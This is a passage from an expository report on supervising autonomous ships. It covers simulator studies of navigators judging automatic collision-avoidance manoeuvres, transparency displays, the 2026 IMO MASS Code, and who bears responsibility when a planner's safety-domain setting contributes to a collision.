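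Their greatest concern is a ship that fails to detect an object and so raises no alarm, whatever its limits are. An operator watching three ships may not notice the object either, partly because they see much the same sensor data as the software. Changing a CPA limit cannot help, because the software has no CPA for the object to compare with the limit.

### Ships at sea

Ships in service have so far kept people nearby. In 2023, Porathe described the shore centre in Horten, Norway, which had workstations for the container ship Yara Birkeland and two ferries that cross the Oslo Fjord several times a day for the grocery company Asko. The ferries still had a bridge crew, although the aim was to remove it. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that the main restriction on both projects was a defined area of sheltered national waters, which is much easier for an operator to understand than a combination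 of 15 limits.

In February and March 2022, the Nippon Foundation's MEGURI2040 programme in Japan tested the container ship Suzaku on a voyage of about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back. The ship sailed mostly under automatic control, with a crew on board and a support centre ashore. Ships from the programme entered service in 2025 and 2026.

A successful voyage shows that the software can sail the route, but not whether a person would have arrived in time if it had failed. To judge that, an outsider would need to know the limits at which the ship calls for help, how often it did so, and how long people took to respond. Without the limits, an outsider cannot tell whether a ship made few calls because it coped well or because it was set to call in too few situations.

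## Simulator experiments on judging and correcting an automatic manoeuvre

A person who responds to an alarm in time still has to judge whether the planned manoeuvre is a good one. This is probably the last chance to notice that someone has set the CPA limit too small or the trigger time too late. Researchers in Norway have tested how well navigators judge such manoeuvres and whether it helps if the software explains its plan.

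### Fifty-six runs on Storfjorden

The experimenters picked eight difficult encounters from records of 1,010 crossings of Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway that is three to four miles wide where ferries cross it. In several of these encounters, the real ships had departed from the COLREGs. The experimenters rebuilt all eight in a full-size bridge simulator, with an 80-metre container ship as the navigators' own ship. Seven navigators each sailed every encounter in random order, for 56 runs in total.

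*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment. The navigators were final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The experimenters told them they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships. The students knew where the ships were, but not what was happening around each one. When a ship needed attention, a red flag went up and the student went to the simulated bridge.

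A chart display there showed the original route and, as a dotted red line, the system's proposed detour. In some encounters the system proposed holding course and speed because the other ship had to give way. The ship would carry out its plan one to two minutes after the call unless the navigator took over. The experimenters kept this time short because earlier calls would be less accurate, but accepted that it might be too short for a navigator to understand the traffic. The captains who described their own emergency calls needed about three minutes. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which takeovers often took longer than expected.

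The experimenters had scripted every manoeuvre on the display instead of using a planner, though the students did not know this, and had deliberately made half of the manoeuvres poor. Three experts independently assessed the encounters to provide an agreed answer against which each student's decision could be compared. According to Madsen and colleagues, none of the poor manoeuvres would have caused a collision, but better ones were available. The students therefore had to tell a mediocre manoeuvre from a good one, which is harder than spotting a course that ends in a collision.

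### Sensitivity and specificity

A supervisor can make a mistake by leaving a bad manoeuvre alone or by overriding a good one. Sensitivity is the share of bad manoeuvres that the supervisor overrides in time, and specificity is the share of good ones that the supervisor leaves alone.

sensitivity = correct interventions / (correct interventions + missed interventions)

specificity = good manoeuvres left alone / (good manoeuvres left alone + needless interventions)

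Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. A supervisor who overrides everything scores 100% for sensitivity, so neither rate means much without the other. The table compares two of the students and the whole group with people who use no judgement.

| Supervisor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always intervenes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Someone who never intervenes | 0% | 100% | 50% |
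| Navigator 1, who intervened in seven of the eight encounters | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| Navigator 4, who intervened in two | At most 50% | At least 75% | At most 75% |
| All seven navigators together | At most 75% | At most 75% | At most 75% |

The students faced 28 good manoeuvres and 28 bad ones. They needlessly overrode at least seven of the good ones, five in a single encounter and at least two more by Navigator 1, so the group's specificity was at most 75%. Its sensitivity happened to be the same, so the students must also have missed at least seven of the bad ones.

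In signal detection theory, a supervisor who catches 75% of bad manoeuvres and wrongly overrides 25% of good ones has a d′ of about 1.35, compared with about 2.5 for the detector in the factory experiment. But the pooled figure of 1.35 probably understates individual navigators' ability. Navigators 1 and 4 may have been about equally good at telling good manoeuvres from bad, while differing greatly in how bad a manoeuvre had to be before they stepped in. If they worked alternate shifts, the same ship with the same settings would behave quite differently from one shift to the next.

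### When navigators were right and wrong

In scenario 8, all seven navigators rightly intervened. In scenario 5, five of the seven intervened although the experts saw no need.

The traffic in scenario 5 was misleading because a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship, although the ferry was the stand-on vessel under Rule 15. Navigators usually interpret a proposed manoeuvre by working out which rule applies. If the software proposes a starboard turn for a ship crossing from the right, they can infer that it has detected the ship and applied the give-way rule. This reasoning fails when another ship isn't following the rule. The experimenters concluded that navigators tend to take over when they find the system's decision hard to explain.

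Two of the five needless interventions led to a close-quarters situation, in which ships come dangerously near each other. Interviews afterwards showed that neither navigator had noticed, and that both thought they had understood the traffic and acted properly. A supervisor who made this mistake at sea would believe the intervention had succeeded and would have no reason to act differently next time.

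Some of the other interventions look less like errors. Several navigators who took over needlessly said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible. The fastest takeover came 15 seconds after the call. These navigators may have accepted the software's manoeuvre and objected only to its timing. Madsen and colleagues report that two participants wanted the system to start its manoeuvre sooner. The students could not change the trigger time, and the display had no button for starting the manoeuvre at once, so they had to take over. The scoring counted this as a needless intervention, even though under Rule 16 a give-way ship should act early.

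Another encounter shows how people can misread a plan that the display draws correctly. Two ships approached from starboard, and the system planned to pass behind the first and then turn to port to keep further from the second. The dotted line seemed to lead to port ahead of both, because it showed where own ship would go but not where the other ships would be by then. All seven students asked for a function that plays the situation forward, much like the one that navigators liked in Wärtsilä's AIM. Four wanted to know which collision rule the system was applying, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account.

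On a scale from 0 to 100, the students gave an average rating of 59 for how easily they could understand the way the system reached its suggestions. These ratings had no clear connection with how often the students intervened or how often they were right. With seven students, only a very strong connection would have shown up, but the result fits the spell-checker experiment, in which users could not tell which version helped them more.

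Participants gave the system an average of 58 for trustworthiness, but only 44 for how comfortable they would be relying on it for critical decisions, with individual answers from 16 to 75. Madsen and colleagues were surprised that the scores were that high when half the suggestions had been poor.

### If bad manoeuvres are rare

No one would deploy a planner that is wrong half the time. Suppose instead that a planner proposes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 10 are bad, and that its supervisor has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%, the highest the group could have achieved. The supervisor corrects seven or eight of the bad manoeuvres and overrides about 248 of the good ones. If more than about one in 33 of those needless interventions creates a new danger, the supervisor creates more dangers than they remove. In scenario 5, two in five needless interventions created a new danger.

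This argument is about proportions and is not a forecast. Scenario 5 was unusually confusing, and the navigators did well in simple traffic, which makes up most of a voyage. A supervisor who has watched hundreds of good manoeuvres would probably override fewer good ones, but might also let more bad ones through. Even so, adding a person with the power to override does not automatically make a ship safer, and a designer who assumes it does should have evidence.

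In this small experiment, seven students sailed eight encounters in one fjord, on one easily handled ship, with a system they had never used before. The experimenters scripted the manoeuvres so that everyone saw the same ones, but this limited the faults to those a navigator had thought of. AIM's faults in the earlier simulations were stranger, such as a safety domain that shrank until a manoeuvre fitted. People might spot such faults more easily, or they might not recognise them at all.

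### Deciding what a planner should disclose

The students had only a line on a chart. A group led by Koen van de Merwe, of the classification society DNV, studied more systematically what a supervisor needs to see. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis, summarises the work. The researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they use to avoid collisions, then used this to work out what the supervisor of an automatic system would need.

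The resulting list was too long to put on one screen. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) sorted it with a model of information processing that Thomas Sheridan developed with two colleagues. In this model, a system gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, then worked through the model in reverse order, because they reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision and only afterwards asks for its reasons. The display therefore starts with the decision and adds the rest in layers.

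| Layer | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, whether own ship intends to give way, and its present and next actions, including speed |
| Analysis | The ships that matter most, with the most dangerous in red, the type of encounter, the room own ship has to manoeuvre, and the factors behind its choice of speed |
| Input | Every ship the system has detected, how it has classified each one, and the state of its sensors |

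Different faults would become visible in different layers. In the example that van de Merwe and colleagues use, the decision layer shows a planned turn of 12 degrees to starboard. An officer can object that the other ship's crew may not notice such a small turn, and Rule 8 requires a noticeable one. The effect of a badly chosen CPA limit would appear in the analysis layer, where a ship turns red because the predicted distance is below the minimum. If the sensors have missed a ship, the decision layer shows a plan that is sensible only for the ships they detected. Only someone who compares the input layer with the radar or the view outside could find the mistake.

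A navigator built 70 simulator encounters for testing the layers, varying the type of encounter, the duty to give way or stand on, the density of traffic and the room to manoeuvre. Two other navigators spent a day and a half checking them. For each encounter, they said whether there was a risk of collision, what kind it was and what own ship should do, then rated how realistic the encounter was. Two more navigators tried the display on five of the encounters, thinking aloud about what the system would do.

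In all 70 encounters, own ship is in conflict with at most one other ship, and there is no risk of grounding, bad weather or technical failure. This makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in the results, but it leaves out the situations that gave AIM the most trouble, where a ship had to give way to one ship while standing on for another.

### Effects on awareness, workload and decisions

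Most of the experiments measure situation awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) quotes a definition of it with three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of the layers in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system displayed in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of disclosure. The navigators' situation awareness improved when the system disclosed more, and their mental workload did not rise. The level of disclosure did affect how long they took to understand a situation, which matters when they have only a minute or two.

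This study had 34 participants, so its evidence is much stronger than the Storfjorden experiment's. But it tested whether navigators understood what the system was doing, and someone can fully understand a plan and still approve it when they should not.

The gap between understanding and judgement was smaller in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), which followed up the students' requests with a new display. The display presented labels, diagrams and simulations in separate layers, and nautical students and licensed navigators used it in a simulator. They preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

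That tendency could cancel out part of the benefit. If a clear display makes people more willing to let the plan run, they will make fewer needless interventions but also miss more of the necessary ones. An experiment that measures only awareness or satisfaction cannot detect this. Detecting it would require something like the Storfjorden scoring, with encounters in which experts have agreed that the plan is bad.

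*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three experiments on operating an industrial plant, gives a further reason for caution. Operators did better when the display showed what the automation was doing to individual components. This benefit did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays. A collision-avoidance planner is closer to the automation in the third experiment, because it perceives, decides and acts in one sequence. The 34 navigators' improved awareness suggests that disclosure can still help with such a system, but the plant result is a reason to test each display.

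### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparison

A supervisor who is given more information must still work out why the planner chose one manoeuvre over another. In a study published in April 2026, Jose and colleagues tried to answer that question directly. A contrastive explanation gives the reason something happened instead of something else, which is usually what people want to know when they ask why it happened.

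The software compares the manoeuvre proposed by Johansen and colleagues' cost-based planner with two others. The first is to continue along the route. The second is of a kind that a navigator might have expected, such as a port turn or a reduction in speed. The software picks the simulated manoeuvre of that kind with the lowest total cost.

It then goes through the costs one at a time and looks for the item on which the proposal beats the alternative by the widest margin. If f(proposal) and f(alternative) are the values of one cost, it selects the cost for which

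f(proposal) − f(alternative)

is most negative. Finally, it puts the matching measure, such as the CPA or the number of a collision rule, into a ready-made sentence.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, own ship must give way. The planner proposes a turn to starboard, and the navigator wonders whether to turn to port instead.

| Cost | Starboard turn (proposed) | Port turn (alternative) | Difference |
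|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Breaking a collision rule | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Departing from the planned course | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | −6 |

The starboard turn's largest advantage is that it breaks no rule, so the explanation names the rule that the port turn would break. It leaves out the smaller difference in collision risk to keep the message short. It also leaves out the one respect in which the port turn is better, because the method considers only factors that favour the proposal.

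This omission matters if someone has chosen a bad setting. Suppose somebody lowers the penalty for the rule breach in the example from 8 to 1. The port turn now has a total penalty of 8 and the starboard turn still has 9, so the planner proposes the port turn. The port turn is worse than the starboard turn on both collision risk and rule compliance. Its only advantage is that it stays closer to the planned course, and this is the reason the operator will read in the explanation. The reason is true, but the operator can't tell from it that the rule penalty is too low.

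An experienced officer would see the port turn on the map and might well object anyway. But the explanation relies on the weights being right, so it cannot show that they are wrong. A display meant to catch bad settings would also need to show the strongest reason against the proposal. In this example, that would be the greater collision risk, and the rule breach would come second because the lowered penalty makes it look unimportant. Only a rule check that ignores the weights would reliably alert the operator to the breach.

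### Four officers and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced mariners, all of whom held or had held senior deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre or decline it and take over. To give them time to think, the software simulated each encounter in advance and displayed its explanation before the manoeuvre was due. The mariners could also pause and rewind the video.

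The encounters were simple in other respects. The boat was 8 metres long, highly manoeuvrable and capable of 34 knots. The sea was calm and there were no shoals. The planner had the exact positions of the other vessels, which travelled in straight lines.

The mariners accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the third trial, in which own ship met two vessels head-on. The three who refused wanted to contact the other vessels and then make a manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. A supervisor can often settle an awkward encounter by radio, and more detail about the planner's costs would not have replaced that contact. Another mariner said that comparing the alternatives had helped them decide to accept the proposal in this trial.

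In a questionnaire afterwards, the mariners rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that they had enough information to decide, perhaps because the display lacked the radar and chart tools they were used to. Their answers also suggested a heavier workload. One had paid little attention to the explanation in the first trial because the track on the map made the plan obvious. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest offering an explanation only when the supervisor asks for one or the encounter is complicated.

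The mariners' own impression of how well they understood the system improved, but the Storfjorden students' impressions had no clear relation to their accuracy. Jose and colleagues did not measure whether the mariners' decisions were right, or compare them with decisions made without explanations. They say that their question of whether explanations help people accept or reject manoeuvres correctly needs further work, and warn that the mariners may have liked the explanations partly because they were new.

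One participant expected comparisons to be more useful on large ships, which respond slowly and so make an early choice harder to reverse. If so, comparisons were less likely to help on the small, fast boat used in the test.

### Approving a manoeuvre and choosing a setting

All these experiments test whether people can understand, approve or reject a manoeuvre in front of them, not whether they can choose settings that will produce good manoeuvres later. No published maritime experiment appears to have let supervisors choose a planner's settings and then measured how the ship behaved.

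Some research comes close. Motz and colleagues recorded the alarm limits that officers used at sea, but no automatic system used those limits to steer the ships. Weber and colleagues changed AIM's settings and observed the results, but no supervisor chose the settings. Navigators did use AIM in the earlier experiment, but the researchers had fixed its CPA and TCPA limits beforehand.

Researchers also tend to leave settings out when they define the supervisor's job. In a review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues distinguished remote supervision, in which the operator watches and steps in when necessary, from remote control. They listed the operator's core tasks as monitoring, supervision, intervention and direct control. Their search terms included transparency, trust and situation awareness, but nothing about settings or thresholds. Song and colleagues likewise organised their review of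 105 studies around situation awareness, collision avoidance and trust.

The danger of a needless correction almost certainly applies to settings too, and is greater there because the change also affects every later encounter. Operators' confidence is probably only weakly linked to their accuracy here as well, since an operator who feels sure that they understand the planner will have little reason to check a new setting.

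The effect of time pressure does not apply to someone choosing settings before a voyage, who can take an hour over it and ask a colleague. The Storfjorden results are too pessimistic about this task in that respect. However, the students could see the ships they had to avoid, while someone choosing a setting has to imagine them, which makes the results too optimistic in another way.

The students' wish to play an encounter forward suggests a way to narrow that gap. A settings page could replay a few dozen recorded encounters with the proposed values and show what the ship would have done in each. The mariners in Jose and colleagues' study suggested a related feature, alternatives with other CPA and TCPA values, and three of the four preferred to pick the alternative themselves. If the display showed how the manoeuvre would change with a CPA of 1.0 mile instead of 0.5, mariners could see the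 effect of a setting in a real encounter before anyone had to commit to it.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to build from existing work. Navigators could practise on half of van de Merwe and colleagues' 70 encounters, then choose a working planner's settings and write down what they expected the ship to do in the other half. Experts who did not know the settings would then judge the manoeuvres, as they did for Storfjorden. The experiment would also need a planner left at its default settings for comparison, since the defaults might do as well on a ship as the neutral threshold did in the factory experiment.

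## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships and responsibility for settings

Regulators have had to write rules for autonomous ships before anyone has measured how well people choose a planner's settings. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has 24 chapters, on subjects from navigation to fire protection. It contains no minimum passing distance, no alarm time and no provision on settings that an operator can adjust. A shipowner who wants to know whether a master ashore may reduce a safety domain from 1.0 mile to 0.3 miles has to work out the answer from more general duties.

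### Scope and timetable

The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, and to the remote operation centres that work with them. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. According to Morgan's *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (2026), IMO has postponed a decision on passenger ships until it has more experience.

Governments have been able to apply the Code since 1 July 2026. Because the Code is voluntary, its provisions use "should" where a binding rule would use "must". According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the Maritime Safety Committee is due to reconvene a working group in December 2026 to plan an experience-building phase for the Code, and IMO intends to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

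The adopted text of the Code treats each function, such as voyage planning or collision avoidance, separately, according to who or what performs it in each phase of the voyage and who supervises. It doesn't use the four degrees of autonomy that Morgan writes the Code covers, which range from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous one. This approach is closer to the view of Rødseth and Wennersberg, who reject levels of autonomy altogether.

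The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides whether the ship meets the Code. It can delegate surveys and certification to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society. The applicant submits a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its limits and how people and software share the work. The ship should be as safe as a conventional one, and it has no privilege over other ships, so the collision rules apply to it in full.

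### What the Code expects of operators and displays

The people in charge of an autonomous ship should be able to supervise its systems, interpret what they report and override them. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take responsibility. IMO does not specify how many minutes count as "ample". Given how long captains take to respond to emergency calls, a flag state would have good reason to question a design with a countdown as short as the one in the Storfjorden experiment.

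Crew and remote operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software. That is hard to reconcile with letting an officer sleep during an unattended watch, unless "prepared" includes someone an alarm will wake in time.

The provision that comes closest to covering settings, in the chapter on software, calls for means to "adjust or override system behaviour in a time frame that minimizes risk". The Code does not define "adjust", which could mean setting a larger safety domain or only ordering a different turn in the present encounter.

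Each ship needs a defined operational envelope. IMO uses the term in the broad sense that Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer, so the envelope includes the division of work between people and software. Each automated system also has narrower limits, called its operational design domain, and should be able to detect whether it is inside them. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and remote operators.

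The Code leaves the limits to the applicant. Its one worked example of a traffic limit, no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, leaves the number open. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, an October 2026 article for IMarEST, the marine engineers' professional body, Liam Talbot writes that engineers still have to settle which measurements define the boundary, how a ship can detect that it is approaching that boundary, and what evidence would show that the fallback is safe. He thinks a goal-based code is right to leave these questions to industry and regulators, and he expects them to be harder for a harbour tug among crewed traffic than for a coastal survey vessel.

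The Code's provisions on alerts build on the existing bridge alert standard. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert, and the system should keep the number of high-priority alerts low. The master should receive alerts at all times. If an operator silences an alert at one workstation, the others should show it. This would reveal when an operator silences an alarm, but not when an operator sets the threshold so low that the alarm never sounds.

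A remote operation centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Only one place may have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show which one has it. When control passes from one workstation to another, "all necessary information" should pass with it. That ought to include the settings in use, since the new operator can't predict the ship's next turn without them.

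The Code is much stricter about the route than about passing distances. The navigation system should not be able to use a new or modified voyage plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct, but the Code requires no such approval for the safety domain. On Muros, the approval step would have given the master a chance to catch the faulty route.

### Whether a new setting counts as a modification

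A shipowner who replaces or updates software may need an additional survey if the change could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software system. The owner should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any hardware, software, operational or management change. A change to the concept itself requires repeating the relevant part of the risk assessment. IMO gives the example of a remote operation centre approved to control one ship, where adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval.

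Whether a smaller safety domain triggers any of this depends largely on what the applicant wrote in the concept of operations. If it states that the ship keeps 1.0 mile clear in open water, reducing the distance to 0.3 miles changes the concept. If it states only that the ship passes others at a safe distance, the operator can probably make the same reduction without a review. Applicants who leave out the numbers therefore get more freedom, unless the flag state requires them.

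Several general duties still apply to a setting that appears in no approved document. The right-hand column of this table is an interpretation, since the Code does not mention settings in any of these places.

| General duty in the Code | What it implies for a setting |
|---|---|
| The master is responsible for safe operation at all times | The master answers for the values in use, whoever entered them |
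| The company has procedures for every foreseeable mode of operation | The procedures name who may change a value and when to change it back |
| The test plan considers boundary conditions and incorrect or unexpected inputs | The maker tries extreme and mistaken values before approval |
| Designers take account of the users' competence and tasks | A user can see what a value will do |
| Logs are detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions | The log includes the values behind each decision |

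The logging duty requires the company to keep data for at least 30 days, but a setting can stay in place for much longer. A log that covered only the last month could show the wrong value in use on the night of an accident but not who chose it. Investigators would then have the same difficulty as on Muros. The company could avoid this by keeping changes to settings permanently, which would take very little storage.

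Classification societies will have to turn these duties into detailed rules on who may change a value and what the owner must test again. For software, the Code refers to a requirement on computer-based systems from their international association, IACS. IACS (2026) reports that it contributed terminology, definitions and technical input to the Code. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees no common benchmark for judging autonomous navigation systems and too little attention to how people will supervise them and intervene. Talbot warns that the sector could fragment if every operator, supplier, regulator and classification society interprets the Code separately. One society might then treat reducing a ship's domain as routine while another required new tests, even though ships certified by both would meet in the same strait.

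### A master who may be ashore

Every autonomous ship has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. If anyone is on board, the master must be on board too. The drafting group agreed on this condition so that the master could exercise overriding authority, according to IMO slides. The master of a crewless ship may work from a remote operation centre.

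Morgan calls the master's ability to intervene "a hard condition, not a general aspiration". The Code is voluntary, so this is too strong, though a flag state can make the ability to intervene a condition of its own approval. The Code also calls for a simple, immediate override of the navigation system that works independently of it.

Under the Code, a new master should have enough time and resources to understand the situation and become "fully familiar" with the ship before taking command from ashore. A master who has not read the planner's settings can hardly meet that standard. But the Code does not limit how many ships one master may command. Someone who takes over six ships at the start of a shift, each with a dozen settings, will need either a lot of time or a display that highlights unusual values.

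### A collision caused by a small domain

Making the master responsible does not settle who is to blame when a setting contributes to an accident. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a method for working this out and applies it to an imaginary collision. A remote operator is about to steer a crewless ship clear of a crewed one when the link fails. The crewless ship switches to autonomous mode, but salt covers its camera lenses and the software cannot identify the other vessel in time. Several of the other ship's crew die.

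Suppose instead that the cameras and the link work, and the fault is in a setting. A crewless cargo ship normally has a safety domain with a radius of 1.0 mile. An operator ashore reduces it to 0.3 miles to get the ship through a crowded strait, and nobody restores it. Six weeks later, in open water, a crewed ship approaches from starboard, so the autonomous ship has to give way. Its radar predicts that the ships will be 0.35 miles apart at their closest. The true distance is 0.05 miles, or about 90 metres, and the radar standard permits an error of that size. The planner finds no conflict and keeps the ship on course. The alarm uses the same 0.3-mile limit, so it doesn't alert anyone ashore. By the time the radar shows the true distance, neither ship can turn clear.

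Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of responsibility. A person or thing has causal responsibility for whatever it helps bring about. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability means exposure to punishment or a claim for compensation. People have moral responsibility if they could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result, and they deserve blame if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that others can expect. In this framework, software can have causal and role responsibility but not legal or moral responsibility, which must be traced to people and institutions.

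Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The small domain meets this test, because the planner would have turned if the domain had been 1.0 mile. The radar error does too, because with exact data the planner would have turned even with a domain of 0.3 miles. Neither was enough alone. The next table adds the people.

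| Who | Part in the collision | What would reduce their blame |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who changed the domain | Entered 0.3 miles and did not restore 1.0 | No procedure told them to restore it |
| Operator on watch | Did not override the planner | No alarm sounded, and they had other ships to watch |
| Master | Left the small domain in force | The display hid the value, or the handover was too short |
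| Owner | Did not check the settings for six weeks | Staff ignored a clear procedure and regular checks |
| Maker | Let the software accept a domain no larger than the radar error | The owner removed a safeguard or ignored a clear warning |

The operator on watch resembles the one in Porter and colleagues' story, who could not send a command because the link had failed. Porter and colleagues do not hold that operator morally responsible for the missing command, but they ask whether the operator could have warned the other ship another way. The operator here had a working link. Their responsibility depends on whether a reasonable person with the same screen and the same number of ships would have noticed the danger without an alarm.

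The master clearly had a duty, but in Porter and colleagues' framework a duty alone does not establish legal liability. A negligence claim also requires that the master breached the duty and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. They add that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A master overseeing six ships with a hidden settings page may have had a duty that nobody could fulfil, but a master who saw the 0.3-mile value and left it in place is in a much worse legal position.

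The owner and the maker could have prevented the collision most easily. The owner could have used a checklist at each handover, and the maker could have set a lower limit on the value. This is a strong case for giving them much of the responsibility, although a court would need to know what the manual required and what each of them knew. Porter and colleagues describe an owner with a similar duty to keep the cameras clean. Under the United Kingdom's 1996 collision regulations, the owner or anyone responsible for the conduct of the ship can be criminally liable for a breach of the rules, even without intent, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Other countries' laws may differ.

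In practice, the blame may fall on the person closest to the accident. Porter and colleagues describe the human operator as a possible "liability sink", who absorbs the legal consequences of failures further up the chain. They cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and engineering failures were also well documented, but only the driver carried criminal liability.

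Settings could make this worse. Porter and colleagues expect claimants to prefer a simple case about badly maintained cameras to a difficult one about how software reached its decision. Claimants could point to a setting just as easily, and a good log shows who chose it and when. The log would not record the designer's earlier decision to let the software accept a setting of 0.3 miles. To judge both decisions fairly, investigators would need the design and test documents as well as the log.

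### Fixed at approval or left to the master

One way to avoid such a collision is to fix the settings when the flag state approves the ship, so that it sails with the settings that were tested. AIM, the program in the earlier simulations, has five main settings: a trigger time and four domain distances. If each could take only five values, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Testing them all in the 70 encounters that van de Merwe and colleagues' navigator built would take 218,750 simulations, compared with 70 for a single fixed set. That many simulations might be feasible, but that many tests with a real ship would not be, and the Code does not accept simulation as a substitute for full-scale tests.

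Fixed values also make a ship more predictable to others, since unequal domains disrupted traffic in the AIM simulations. They place responsibility for the choice of values on the maker and the approving authority, who have time to study it. The factory experiment also supports fixed values, because the neutral threshold succeeded there without being changed.

One argument for leaving the settings to the master is that, under the collision rules, a safe distance depends on circumstances such as weather and traffic. The Code also calls for systems that can adapt to changing environments and tasks, and for companies to maintain the master's overriding authority. It also seems unfair to hold a master responsible for a distance they know is wrong but cannot change.

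A master who cannot change the settings can still override the planner, but one who disagrees with the domain would have to do so repeatedly, with the risks that interventions carried in the Storfjorden experiment. Fixing the settings may therefore prevent errors in choosing them but lead to more errors when masters intervene.

An intermediate arrangement is possible under the Code, although IMO does not propose one for settings. The certificate's record lists the ship's limits separately for different modes of operation, and the concept of operations describes how and when to change mode. A flag state could therefore approve one set of values for open water, another for coastal traffic and a third for narrow straits. Testing three sets on the 70 encounters takes 210 simulations. AIM already offers presets of this kind.

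An approved range would give the master more freedom but would be harder to test. Tests at its ends could miss a sudden jump in the middle, like the one in the cost-based planner. The range would also need an upper limit, so that a stand-on ship does not turn too soon.

Permission to change a setting can depend on the person as well as the value, as it does in B ZERO. In the imaginary collision, restricting who can change it would not have stopped an authorised person from entering 0.3 miles. A minimum of 0.5 miles would have stopped them, and an automatic return to the open-water values after the strait would have corrected the mistake.

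Kei recommends introducing autonomy in steps, with testing at each stage. Similarly, a ship could start with a few approved sets of settings and gain wider ranges as evidence accumulates. The experience-building phase could supply that evidence if flag states collected the settings in use, every change to them and the number of interventions, along with the accident reports. The working group that meets in December could ask for these records before ships begin to discard them after 30 days.
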